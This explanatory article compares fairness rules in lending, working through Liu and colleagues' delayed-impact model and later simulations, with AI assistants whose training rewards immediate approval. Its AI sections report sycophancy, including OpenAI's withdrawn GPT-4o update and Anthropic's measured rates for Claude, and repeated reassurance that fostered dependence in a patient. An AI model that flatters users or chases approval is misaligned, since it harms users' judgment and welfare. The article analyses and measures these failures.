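# Decisions That Serve People Now and Harm Them Later: From Fair Lending Rules to AI Assistants

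## What is a decision that serves people now and harms them later?

Some decisions help a person at first but leave them worse off months or years later. Computer scientists have studied such decisions mainly in lending, where banks use statistical scores to choose who gets a loan, and more recently in AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions and give advice in ordinary language.

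### A loan and a reassurance

A bank lends to an applicant whose credit score, a number that summarises how likely a person is to repay, meets its threshold. Some months later the borrower stops paying. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) point out in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that a default lowers both the bank's profit and the borrower's credit score, while repayment raises both.

The average credit score of people who had recently defaulted on federal student loans dropped 91 points, from 567 to 476, between the third quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2025, according to *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026), a Liberty Street Economics post by researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. A default typically stays on the record for seven years, and most of these borrowers will have no access to ordinary credit in that time. These are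 government loans rather than bank loans. Many of the borrowers were also behind on other debts, so the default may not account for the whole drop.

In the assistant's case, the harm builds more slowly. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a user who keeps asking an assistant about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. Each time, the assistant reassures the user that the other person is probably busy and that there is no need to overthink it. Any one of these answers may well be right, but over weeks they can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the relationship.

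Anderson and colleagues invented their user, but psychiatrists have started to meet people like this. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a patient in her mid-20s with an anxiety disorder and depression. Hailey uploaded screenshots of her conversations with a new partner and asked ChatGPT whether he was losing interest. After a breakup, she asked whether they would get back together. The answers made her feel more confident in the short term, but over about two years she came to trust her own judgment less, and she told her therapist that she was worried about becoming dependent. ChatGPT was always available, whereas friends would eventually have tired of her questions. The report cannot establish that ChatGPT caused her loss of confidence, because it covers a single patient, who had sought reassurance from other people long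 before, and it used no standardised measures.

The loan and the reassurance each met the standard used at the time, because the applicant's score cleared the threshold and the user welcomed the reply. Each also changed the person, the loan through a credit record and the reassurance through habits and self-trust, but neither standard included that change. The bank does allow for the chance of default, but it counts only the money it would lose, not the drop in the borrower's credit score.

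### Static criteria, proxies and horizons

A static criterion is a standard that someone checks at one moment, without considering how the decision changes people. One example is the rule that a bank must approve applicants from two groups at the same rate. An inspector can check this from a list of applicants and decisions, without knowing what happened to the people who got loans. Liu and colleagues proved that such a rule can lower the average credit score of the group it was meant to protect. Raters' preference for one AI answer over another is also a static criterion.

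Static criteria are useful because they are quick and inexpensive, and people can apply them before any harm occurs. A bank that has to answer an applicant this week cannot wait seven years to find out whether the loan was a good idea.

A proxy is a quantity that people optimise because the one they care about is hard to observe. A school that wants educated pupils but drills them for the exam is optimising a proxy. For AI assistants, the usual proxy is immediate approval, a judgement of a response given during or right after the interaction, such as a rating or a choice between two answers. It stands in for later welfare, which is how well the person fares over the days to years after the interaction, by some stated measure. Developers rely on approval because it is plentiful. Anderson and colleagues explain that training drifts towards plentiful signals because the outcomes people care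 about arrive late and are hard to observe at scale. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, object to the underlying assumption that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them over time.

The horizon is the length of time over which someone counts the effects of a decision. It is a few minutes for a person rating a chatbot's answer and might be seven years for a borrower's credit record. A longer horizon includes more of a decision's effects, but also more of everything else that happens to a person. Liu and colleagues confined their analysis to a single round of lending partly because the wider economy may matter more than any bank's rule over long periods.

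Two choices that seem equally good at first can have different effects even a few minutes later. In *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, Wang (2026) randomly assigned 380 adults to one of two styles of chatbot comfort. Participants found both styles equally helpful and felt similar relief. A few minutes later, when they faced a new upset without the chatbot, those who had received repeated reassurance recovered less well than those whose chatbot had helped them choose their own way of coping. The study covered only one short session, so it doesn't show whether either style leads to lasting dependence.

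### How preference training works

An assistant starts out as a language model, a program that has learned to continue text by predicting what comes next. Predicting text is a different task from helping a user, so developers train the model further. Much of this further work is preference training, which adjusts the model towards responses that raters or users prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applied it to the language model GPT-3. Contractors began by writing sample answers for the model to imitate. Preference training proper then took three steps:

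1. People compare answers. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranks them from best to worst. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its labelling work, and the prompts for this step numbered about 33,000.
2. Developers fit a reward model. This is a second program, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The developers adjust it until it predicts which answers the contractors would prefer, and it can then score answers that no person has read.
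3. Developers optimise the assistant against the reward model. The assistant answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and go round again.

The human judgement comes from the contractor, who ranks the answers before anyone has acted on them. The contractor is usually not the person who asked the question. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and the model generated the answers. A contractor who prefers the kinder of two replies to a worried partner will never hear how the relationship went. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they write that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

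The reward model's score is therefore a proxy for the contractors' opinion, which is itself a proxy for benefit to the user. A more accurate reward model matches the contractors' opinion more closely, but it doesn't make that opinion a better guide to what later happens to the user.

Developers have added other signals since 2022. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. One update that spring also drew on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These buttons let the people who received the advice judge it themselves, but a click records their reaction to the reply, not how the advice turned out. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users, and admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on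 short-term feedback".

Another change is to let an AI system do the judging. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training on invented requests for relationship advice. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, writes two responses to each request, and a separate copy of Claude grades them against a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Such a document can direct the grader to consider the user's long-term interests, which a thumbs-up button can't do. But the grader sees only the text and has to guess how a response would affect the user. Sharma, McCain and colleagues say in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that human feedback remains central to this stage of training and that most preference datasets record short-term preferences.

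### Bad advice, repeated advice and harm to others

People who worry about pleasing assistants often run together three problems that call for different remedies.

Sometimes the advice is bad from the start but looks good. Anthropic gives the example of an assistant agreeing that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user when the facts do not justify it. Using an automatic classifier, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. The consequences may take months to arrive, but a better-informed or more careful judge could mark the answer down immediately.

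Advice can also be good once and harmful when repeated. "They're probably just busy" may be a fair reading of the evidence on each of twenty evenings, but the habit of asking does damage. *The comfort paradox in emotional AI* describes a loop in which distress leads a person to seek reassurance, and the relief it brings makes them more likely to seek it next time. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, worry that chatbots could undermine a standard treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder in this way, because patients in that treatment practise facing a fear without the ritual that relieves it. Sharma and colleagues describe a slower accumulation, in which someone acts on a mistaken belief, makes the next choice in circumstances the mistake has shaped, and may not notice the drift.

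Even a careful reviewer who reads one reply at a time will miss this kind of harm, because no single reply contains it. Making the assistant more frank may not fix it either. Hailey knew that chatbots flatter and told ChatGPT not to sugarcoat its answers. She found replies more credible when they opened with a warning that they would be hard to read, and she kept asking whether ChatGPT was just saying that.

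Finally, an assistant can harm someone who is not in the conversation. Anthropic found Claude agreeing that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side, and helping people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. The partner or friend is harmed, while the user may be content both that evening and ten years later. Measuring only the user's welfare would then miss the harm, however long one waited. Anderson and colleagues therefore separate the question of when to measure welfare from the question of whose welfare to measure. Decisions that serve people now and harm them later raise the first question. They include bad advice that looked good and good advice that does harm when repeated. Harm to outsiders is relevant only when it also harms the user, as when one-sided advice damages a relationship the user wanted to keep.

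### When approval and later welfare agree

Serving people now often does them no harm later. A person who asks for working code and gets it is pleased today and no worse off next month. Anderson and colleagues want assistants to offer a mode trained for long-term well-being, but they still accept immediate preference as a reasonable target for coding, summarising and looking things up. Preference training also made GPT-3 more accurate. Ouyang and colleagues found that invented material fell from 41% to 21% on tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source text.

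The danger seems concentrated in personal matters. Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs or lead them to judge or act against their own values. They found moderate or severe signs in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The classifiers rated single transcripts, and nobody followed the users to see how they fared. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with such signs received a thumbs-up more often than average. This could mean that approval is a misleading sign of benefit in these cases or, as Sharma and colleagues allow, that many people simply like to hand decisions over.

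People can also dislike something that benefits them later. A hard gym session and a mentor's blunt criticism of a weak plan are both unpleasant, but both do a person good. An assistant that has learned from approval will tend to leave out such criticism, and the user will not know that anything is missing.

Denton and colleagues want training methods that can tell when short-run and long-run goals support each other and when they conflict. Nobody yet has a general rule for this in AI assistants. Lending allows a more exact distinction because a credit score measures the borrower's condition both before and after the loan.

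## How can a fairness rule harm the group it protects?

A fairness rule can harm a group by leading a bank to lend to members who are unlikely to repay. Liu and colleagues prove this using a mathematical model in which a bank lends once to members of two groups, and each borrower's credit score then rises if they repay or falls if they default. They derive the exact conditions under which a rule helps or harms a group.

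"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" compares a bank that only maximises profit with banks that also follow a fairness rule. Demographic parity requires a bank to lend to both groups at the same rate, so a bank that lends to 60% of one group must lend to 60% of the other. Equal opportunity applies only to people who would repay, and requires the bank to lend to the same share of them in each group. Under either rule, the bank still picks the most profitable policy that the rule allows. That policy usually needs a different score threshold for each group, and using different thresholds could face legal challenges.

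### The model

Call the disadvantaged group A and the other group B. The model has five parts:

- The score distribution, π(x), is the share of a group that has credit score x.
- The selection policy, τ(x), is the probability that the bank lends to someone with score x.
- The repayment probability, ρ(x), is the chance that someone with score x repays. It is the same in both groups, because Liu and colleagues assume that the score captures everything relevant to repayment.
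- The bank's utility, u(x), is its expected profit from lending to someone with score x.
- The expected score change, Δ(x), is how far a loan moves the borrower's own score on average.

Both u and Δ depend on the chance of repayment, ρ(x). If a repaid loan adds 75 points to a score and a default takes away 150, the expected change in score is Δ(x) = 75ρ(x) − 150(1 − ρ(x)). The bank's utility has the same form, with money in place of points.

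The quantity of most interest is the change in a group's mean score, Δμ. To find it, multiply the share of people at each score by their chance of getting a loan and by the expected change, then add up the results:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

The sum covers the whole group, and anyone the bank refuses adds zero to it. A policy causes active harm if Δμ is negative, meaning that the group's average score falls. It causes relative harm if Δμ is lower than it would have been under a bank that only maximised profit. A group can therefore suffer relative harm even while its average score rises.

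An invented example shows how these parts fit together. Repayment gains the borrower 75 points and default costs 150, while the bank gains 1 unit of money from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. People come in three kinds:

| Chance of repaying | People in A (of 100) | People in B (of 100) | Expected score change, Δ | Bank's expected profit, u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 80 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
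| 70% | 30 | 0 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | −60 | −2 |

For someone with a 70% chance of repaying, the expected score change is 0.7 × 75 − 0.3 × 150 = 7.5 points. The bank's expected profit is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. On average, this loan raises the borrower's score but loses the bank money.

### The outcome curve

Suppose the bank lends first to the people most likely to repay and works its way down. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any given number of loans, this order is best for both the bank and the group. The outcome curve then plots the group's mean change against the share of the group that gets loans.

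For group A, the curve starts at zero and rises to 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points when the bank has lent to the top 20%. Lending to the next 30% adds 0.3 × 7.5 = 2.25 points, which brings the mean change to its peak of 12.75. Further loans lower the mean, because everyone further down has a 40% chance of repaying and loses 60 points on average. If the bank lends to 80% of the group, the extra loans subtract 0.3 × 60 = 18 points and the mean change is −5.25. The curve crosses zero at about 71%, where active harm begins. At 100%, the mean change is −17.25 points.

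The curve always has this arched shape, because each new borrower has a lower score than the one before. If every member of a group has a score too low to gain on average from a loan, the curve slopes down from the start.

### Why profit alone causes no active harm

Without a fairness rule, the bank in the example lends only to people with a 90% chance of repaying, who make up 20% of group A and 80% of group B. The mean score rises by 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points in group A and by 0.8 × 52.5 = 42 points in group B.

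Neither group suffers active harm. Liu and colleagues show that this holds generally if Δ(x) is positive wherever u(x) is positive, meaning that any loan the bank expects to profit from also raises the borrower's score on average. A bank that maximises profit lends only where u is positive, and therefore only where Δ is positive. The change in each group's average score is then a sum of positive terms, so it cannot be negative.

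The assumption is plausible for an ordinary bank, which loses the money it lent if the borrower defaults but earns only the interest if the borrower repays. In the example, the bank needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even, while a two-thirds chance is enough to keep the borrower's score from falling on average. The assumption can fail for a lender that charges very high interest or recovers most of its money after a default. If the bank lost only 0.5 on each default, a loan to someone with a 40% chance of repaying would earn it 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 on average. A bank seeking only profit would then lend to everyone in A, which would lower the group's mean score by 17.25 points.

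Avoiding active harm is also a low standard. The profit-maximising bank lends to only 20% of group A, although A's mean score would rise most if it lent to 50%. It therefore refuses another 30 of every 100 people in A, whose scores would have risen on average. B's mean score meanwhile rises four times as much as A's, so in this model the harm of being denied an opportunity appears as a growing gap between the groups.

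### When demographic parity helps and when it over-lends

Under demographic parity, the bank has to lend to the same share of applicants in both groups. It can approve more applicants from A, fewer from B, or do both. The cheapest option depends on how large A is.

If A makes up 10% of 1,000 applicants, raising the common rate from 50% to 80% adds 30 loans in A, which lose 2 each, and 270 loans in B, which earn 0.5 each. The bank loses 60 on A and gains 135 on B, so it raises the rate. If A makes up 30%, the same increase adds 90 loans in A and 210 in B. The bank would lose 180 and gain only 105, so it keeps the rate at 50%.

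| Common lending rate | Bank's profit if A is 10% | Bank's profit if A is 30% | Change in A's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 100 | +10.5 |
| 50% | 220 | 160 | +12.75 |
| 80% | 295 | 85 | −5.25 |

Raising the lending rate above 80% would lose money in both groups. The same rule therefore raises A's mean score by 12.75 points when A is 30% of the population and lowers it by 5.25 when A is 10%. The effect changes from harm to benefit when A's share of the population reaches 20%. If A is more than half of the population, the bank keeps lending to 20% of A and complies by refusing good customers in B. A then gains nothing from the rule, and B's improvement shrinks from 42 points to 10.5.

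Liu and colleagues prove that parity can help or harm group A, depending partly on A's size. If the profit-maximising bank lends to a larger share of B than of A, and is not already past the peak of A's curve, there is a range of sizes for A in which parity leaves A better off than profit maximisation alone. If lending to A at B's usual rate would lower A's mean score, parity causes active harm whenever A is small enough. This is because a small group's bad loans cost the bank little compared with the profit it would lose by turning away good customers in the large group to achieve parity.

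In a shorter 2019 version of the paper, Liu and colleagues point out that people might call a group disadvantaged because of either condition, low scores or small numbers. The rule is therefore most likely to harm the kind of group it was written to protect.

Outcomes within A vary a lot. When the bank lends to 80% of A, 50 people in every 100 still have an expected gain. The mean falls because of the 30 borrowers with a 40% chance of repaying, of whom about 18 default and lose 150 points each. The other 12 repay, and may be glad that the rule got them a loan.

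### When equal opportunity over-lends and when it under-lends

Equal opportunity directs the bank's attention to people who will repay, so it looks safer, but the bank cannot tell who those people are. Of the 100 people in A, 59 would be expected to repay, compared with 80 in B. The 59 include 18 from the group most likely to repay, 21 from the middle group and 20 from the least likely. The profit-maximising bank lends to 18 of the 59 in A, or 31%, and 72 of the 80 in B, or 90%.

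To reach 90% of the repayers in A, the bank has to lend to about 85% of the group, because a third of the repayers are among the people with a 40% chance of repaying. If A is 10% of the population, this is the most profitable way to comply, and A's mean score falls by 8.4 points, which is worse than under parity. If A is 15%, the bank prefers to cut its lending in B to 59% and lend to 50% of A. A's mean score then rises by 12.75 points, while parity would still cause active harm.

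Neither rule is always better. Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity, like parity, can cause active harm when A is small. They also find settings where parity harms A while equal opportunity helps, and others where the reverse happens.

Equal opportunity is the safer rule in at least one case. Suppose the two groups' scores have the same spread but A's are lower, the chance of repaying rises in a straight line with the score, and lending to everyone in A who scores above the group's average would raise that average. Then, for a range of sizes of group A, parity causes active harm while equal opportunity brings improvement. Wherever parity brings improvement, equal opportunity does too.

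Equal opportunity can also lead a bank to lend too little when A is sharply divided between very good and very bad risks. Parity never does this if the bank would otherwise select a larger share of B than of A. Liu and colleagues construct a case where scores run from 1 to 6, the chance of repaying is proportional to the score, and the bank breaks even at 4. Suppose 80% of A score 5 and the rest score 1, while 90% of B score 5 and the rest score 3.

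Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to everyone who scores 5. It selects a smaller share of A than of B, but it reaches about 95% of A's repayers and 94% of B's, because hardly any of the people it refuses in A would have repaid. A is therefore the favoured group by the standard of equal opportunity. If A is a minority and the bank loses as much on an applicant who scores 3 as it earns on one who scores 5, the least expensive way to comply is to refuse a few good applicants in A. Their scores would have risen if they had received loans, so the rule causes relative harm to A, the group it was meant to help.

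### The simulation with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues then ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. They compared Black borrowers with non-Hispanic white borrowers, setting the groups at 18% and 82% of the population. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. Here they let the chance of repaying at a given score differ between the groups, to match the records.

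The researchers assumed that repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150, as in the invented example. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it gained from a repayment, demographic parity led it to over-lend, and the Black group's average score fell. Equal opportunity and maximizing profit alone both raised that average by similar amounts. When the bank lost ten times as much, no policy caused active harm. A bank that loses more on each default has a stronger reason to comply with a fairness rule by lending less to the larger group.

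The simulation used real people's credit scores and repayment rates, but it assumed how much scores would change and how much the bank would lose on defaults. It shows that the harmful case can arise with realistic groups, but not how often it arises in practice. Liu has published the code, so anyone can rerun it with different values for these assumptions.

### When the bank underestimates the group

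A bank may have worse information about some groups than about others. Liu and colleagues consider a bank that systematically underestimates the scores of group A. The bank then lends to fewer people in A than it would with correct scores, whether it maximises profit or follows parity. It also lends to fewer of them under equal opportunity if the errors make it underestimate how many of the people in A who would repay it lends to.

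The case for fairness rules is stronger when scores understate A's chance of repaying, because the profit-maximising bank then stops even further short of the peak. Suppose that the 50 people in A who seem to have a 40% chance of repaying really have a 70% chance. A bank under parity that lends to 80% of A still expects to lose money on them, but their scores rise by 7.5 points on average. A's mean rises by 15 points instead of falling by 5.25. Whether parity harms a group therefore depends partly on how accurate the group's scores are.

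### Aiming at the score itself

If the purpose is to improve A's condition, a bank could aim at that directly. Liu and colleagues propose maximising A's Δμ while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. They prove that the best policy is to lend to applicants from the highest score down until the bank either reaches the peak of the outcome curve or has given up that amount of profit.

With 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are in A, the profit-maximising bank in the example earns 370. Parity cuts its profit to 295 and lowers A's mean by 5.25 points. If the bank instead lends to 50% of A and keeps its lending to B unchanged, it earns 355, giving up 15 in profit rather than 75, and raises A's mean by 12.75 points.

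A milder form of parity can cause the same harm. Instead of requiring equal rates, a regulator could charge the bank for the difference between them. Liu and colleagues show that such penalties produce policies between profit alone and the full rule. In the example, a charge of 1 for each percentage point of difference makes it worthwhile for the bank to lend to 50% of A, but no more. A charge of 3 leads the bank to lend to 80%, which causes active harm. The regulator would have to know the outcome curve to set the right charge.

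Under direct optimisation, the bank still selects 80% of B and only 50% of A, a gap that parity was designed to close. A higher average score will not satisfy someone who thinks equal access matters in itself. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, suggest treating equal rates as a long-term goal. On this view, a bank or government should first improve the conditions that make one group less able to qualify, and equal rates would then follow without a rule to enforce them. They welcome the proposal by Liu and colleagues because it starts from the goal and works backwards to the decision.

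### How much depends on the assumptions

The basic model assumes that a refusal does not lower the applicant's credit score. Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that a denied application lowers a score only slightly compared with a default. They also show how to include a drop in score after a refusal. Their results hold as long as the average score, with that drop included, does not fall when the bank maximises profit.

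Whether A is better off under parity or profit alone depends on how many points a refused applicant loses. The bank in the example refuses 80% of A under profit alone and 20% under parity (with A at 10% of the population). If each refused applicant lost more than about 26 points, A would be better off under parity. At 50 points, A's mean would fall by 29.5 under profit alone and by 15.25 under parity, so parity would still cause active harm, but less than profit alone.

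Being refused a loan can also harm people in ways a credit score doesn't measure. *Expanding Credit Access* reports a field experiment in which researchers randomly assigned loans to applicants at the margin of approval. Although the loans carried an annual interest rate of 200%, borrowers had significant net benefits across a wide range of outcomes. This is evidence that refusal hurt marginal applicants, at least at that lender. It doesn't show that lending to less creditworthy applicants would also have helped them.

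Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, added a 50-point score drop for refused applicants and tested the model on the same kind of 2003 data. In their version, the bank balances its own losses against the worse-off group's rejection rate, which is given an adjustable weight. After scores have changed, the bank applies the same policy again. When repayment added 75 points and default subtracted 150, for every weight below about 0.19 there was a higher weight that did at least as well on both the bank's losses and the group's rejection rate, and better on one of them.

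The bank benefits because borrowers who repay return as safer customers. With a weight of 0.19 on fairness, the credit score threshold fell from about 655 to about 580 for Black applicants and stayed the same for white applicants. The case for fairness grew with the reward for repayment. The critical weight was about 0.09 when repayment added 37.5 points to a borrower's score and 0.27 when it added 150. But when the bank tried to equalise the two groups' rejection rates, as parity requires, it also turned away more white applicants, and its losses were lowest with no weight on fairness.

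Valdrighi and colleagues also explain when a small push towards fairness avoids lowering scores. The chance of repayment at which the bank breaks even has to be higher than the chance at which the borrower does, as Liu and colleagues assumed. The bank would refuse people whose chances fall between the two, although a loan would raise their scores. The 30 people in A with a 70% chance are an example.

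A bank's results can improve even as its borrowers become worse off. In one test, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that repaying a loan does not raise a borrower's score, and they judged the bank by the accuracy of its decisions. Lending to more Black applicants lowered their average chance of repaying, yet the bank's accuracy improved because it could correctly refuse the extra borrowers once they had defaulted.

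The model also requires someone to know Δ(x), and the constants in the simulation are rough. In March 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that a newly reported student-loan delinquency lowers credit scores by an average of 87 points for people who start below 620 and by as much as 171 for those with the best scores, according to NBC Philadelphia. CBS News reported that about a million borrowers lost at least 150 points in the first three months of 2025. But the simulation's fixed penalty of 150 points probably overstates the loss for people with low scores, who are the ones an overly lenient rule brings in.

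If the least likely repayers in the example lost 87 points for a default instead of 150, their scores would fall by 22.2 points on average rather than 60. Lending to 80% of A would then raise the group's mean score by about 6 points. There would be no active harm, but A would still gain less than the 10.5 points it gains when the lender considers only profit. Student-loan delinquencies are only a rough guide to defaults on bank loans, and the 75-point gain from repayment is just as uncertain.

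Schwöbel and Remmers argue that a function like Δ is hard to construct in practice because it requires knowing how a decision today affects a person's condition years later. They also note that Liu and colleagues set out to study well-being but measured credit scores. A borrower might use a loan to buy a car, find a better job and still default. Liu and colleagues remark that many of their results hold for any measure of well-being, but using another one would require estimating Δ for it.

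*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) introduces an algorithm called ELF, which does not need a formula linking decisions to their later effects. Its users still have to choose which later effect counts, such as a household's savings rate.

The bank in the model lends only once, and its scoring system never changes. In reality, a fairness rule may affect how much effort a lender puts into scoring people accurately. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a 2022 result by Fu and colleagues, in which a fairness rule gives firms less reason to invest in accurate predictions and can leave everyone worse off, including the protected group. Lending also changes borrowers' scores. After the bank in the example has lent to 80% of A, about 18 of the 30 riskiest borrowers have scores 150 points lower and 12 have scores 75 points higher, so its next round of lending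 starts from a different mix of scores. Later models follow such changes over many rounds.

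## Does the result hold over many rounds and in richer models?

Over many rounds, a fairness rule can leave a group worse off, change very little, or permanently close the gap between groups. The outcome depends largely on what researchers assume an acceptance, a default or a refusal does to a person. Economists found something similar in hiring models 25 years before Liu and colleagues studied loans.

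### Rules that change the incentive to improve

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, modelled a job market in which workers first decide whether to pay for training. Employers cannot see whether a worker has the skills for a good job. They see only an imperfect test result, and they set a higher pass mark for a group they believe to be less skilled.

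In a made-up example, a good job is worth 10 to a worker and training costs 3. If 80% of trained workers and 30% of untrained workers pass, training is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so people train. If the pass mark is so high that only 25% of trained workers and 5% of untrained workers pass, training is worth only 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than it costs. Few people in the group then train, and the employers' low opinion of them becomes correct.

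A rule that employers must give good jobs to both groups at the same rate can break this circle or keep it going. Employers who still expect few skilled workers in a group may comply by lowering its pass mark, perhaps until 95% of trained and 80% of untrained workers pass. Training then raises a worker's chance of passing by only 15 percentage points, which makes it worth 1.5, so few people train. The rule does harm in this model by weakening the incentive to train, whereas in the lending model it leads people into loans they cannot repay.

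Hu and Chen (2018) reached a more hopeful result in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*. In their model, workers start in a temporary job market, where firms must hire from both groups at the same rate, and then move to a permanent one, where firms hire whoever has the best record. Each worker's good record also improves their group's reputation, which encourages later members to invest in skills. The disadvantaged group catches up, and the hiring rule can then end. Under some market conditions, nobody ends up worse off than if firms had ignored group membership.

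However, equality may not last if chance keeps separating the groups. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) describes a deliberately simple model in which two groups with equal advantages reach parity on average, but luck repeatedly creates temporary gaps between them. If one group has a very small advantage from network effects, the gap becomes permanent. A temporary rule would not be enough to keep the groups equal in such a world.

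### Equal decisions in every round

In *Fairness is not static*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) simulated Liu and colleagues' lending model over many rounds, letting the same people apply again with their changed scores. As in the single round, a bank following equal opportunity sometimes lent too freely to the disadvantaged group, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than under a bank that only maximised profit. The group also received more loans, so its members could be better or worse off depending on whether one counts loans or scores.

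The simulation also exposed a problem with the rule itself. Srinivasan (2020) explains in *ML-fairness-gym* that a bank can reach the same share of repayers in both groups every year and still reach different shares over the whole period, so a check of any single year would miss the gap. Suppose the bank lends to 50% of each group's repayers in the first year and 90% in the second. If group A has 100 repayers in the first year and 20 in the second, the bank reaches 68 of 120, or 57%. If group B has 20 and then 100, it reaches 100 of 120, or 83%.

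Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, allowed people to respond to decisions in two opposite ways. An accepted person may gain resources and confidence, which the researchers call the "leg-up" effect, or may see less need to make an effort, which they call "lack of motivation". If α is the share of a group that is qualified, it changes from one round to the next according to

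αₜ₊₁ = g₀(1 − αₜ) + g₁αₜ

Let g₀ be the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified, and g₁ the chance that a qualified person stays qualified. Both depend on whom the institution accepts. The share of people who are qualified stops changing when it reaches g₀ / (1 − g₁ + g₀).

An invented example shows how much the effect of leniency depends on how people respond to acceptance. A strict institution accepts 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people, while a lenient one accepts 90% and 50%. Suppose first that acceptance helps people. Unqualified people become qualified 50% of the time if accepted and 20% if refused, while qualified people stay qualified 90% of the time if accepted and 70% if refused. Leniency then raises the long-run qualified share from 65% to 74%. If acceptance instead harms people, with the figures for accepted and refused people swapped, leniency lowers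 the share from 63% to 56%.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a fairness rule can narrow or widen the long-run gap between groups. The effect depends on which response dominates and on whether equally qualified people from the two groups look alike to the institution. The shares may also swing back and forth without settling, as they did in the simulation that used records of criminal defendants.

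### Who keeps applying

People can also respond by giving up, and a rule about how to treat applicants does not help those who have stopped applying. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate loan applicants who stop applying after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how their peers fare.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) builds a lending simulator around this problem. Eutopia contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth is based on American census income data. The men are about $13,000 richer on average. A borrower who repays gains 17% of the loan, and a borrower who defaults neither gains nor loses. People apply more often when their group is richer than average and when the bank has recently approved other members of the group.

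The bank learns its lending policy by trial and error. In some versions it tries to equalise decisions by following equal opportunity, and in others it tries to equalise outcomes, meaning the average wealth of men and women. The table gives results for a bank that takes account of how people respond to its decisions.

| What the bank aims at | Total profit (millions) | Final wealth gap (thousands of dollars) | Growth of men's wealth relative to women's |
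|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 times |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 times |
| Profit and equal wealth, adjustable weight | 1.30 | 72 | 1.06 times |
| Profit and equal wealth, fixed weight | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 times |

The equal opportunity bank soon met its target and then behaved almost like a bank without one. It approved about 65% of applications from each group, but men filed 5.8 million and women 1.5 million. By the end, men had received an average of 318 loans each and women 80. The share of women who received a loan in a given period peaked at between 5% and 7% and then fell to 1.8%. About a quarter of the men and a fifth of the women never received a loan.

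A bank that aims at equal wealth cannot relax in this way, because the gap reopens whenever one group starts to apply more. Palit and colleagues report that such a bank kept two-thirds of the maximum profit when they fixed the weight on equality by hand. When the bank adjusted the weight itself, raising it whenever the gap was too wide, it kept only 17%, though it also spread loans more evenly within each group.

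Measuring outcomes was not enough to produce equality. When the bank tried to raise the wealth of whichever group was poorer, it overshot, and women's wealth grew ten times as fast as men's. The equal opportunity version of that aim, which raises the approval rate of the worse-served group, left a much smaller average gap of 208 and earned 6.71 million, although the group that came out ahead varied between runs. The success of the equal-wealth rule also depended on how strongly people responded. Its average gap grew almost fivefold when Palit and colleagues used the adjustable weight to double the strength of those responses.

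### Lending as an investment

A bank that expects to see its borrowers again has a financial reason to help them improve. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, measure the cost of fairness as the share of profit that a bank gives up:

Price of fairness = 1 − (best profit under the rule ÷ best profit without it)

Jabbari and Wang study a rule that limits the gap between two groups' average scores after the bank has lent. In a single round, a bank that already makes every profitable loan can narrow the gap only by making unprofitable loans or refusing profitable ones. They prove that, in the worst case over all possible populations, this costs the bank nearly all of its profit when the permitted gap is close to zero, even if the two groups start with almost identical scores.

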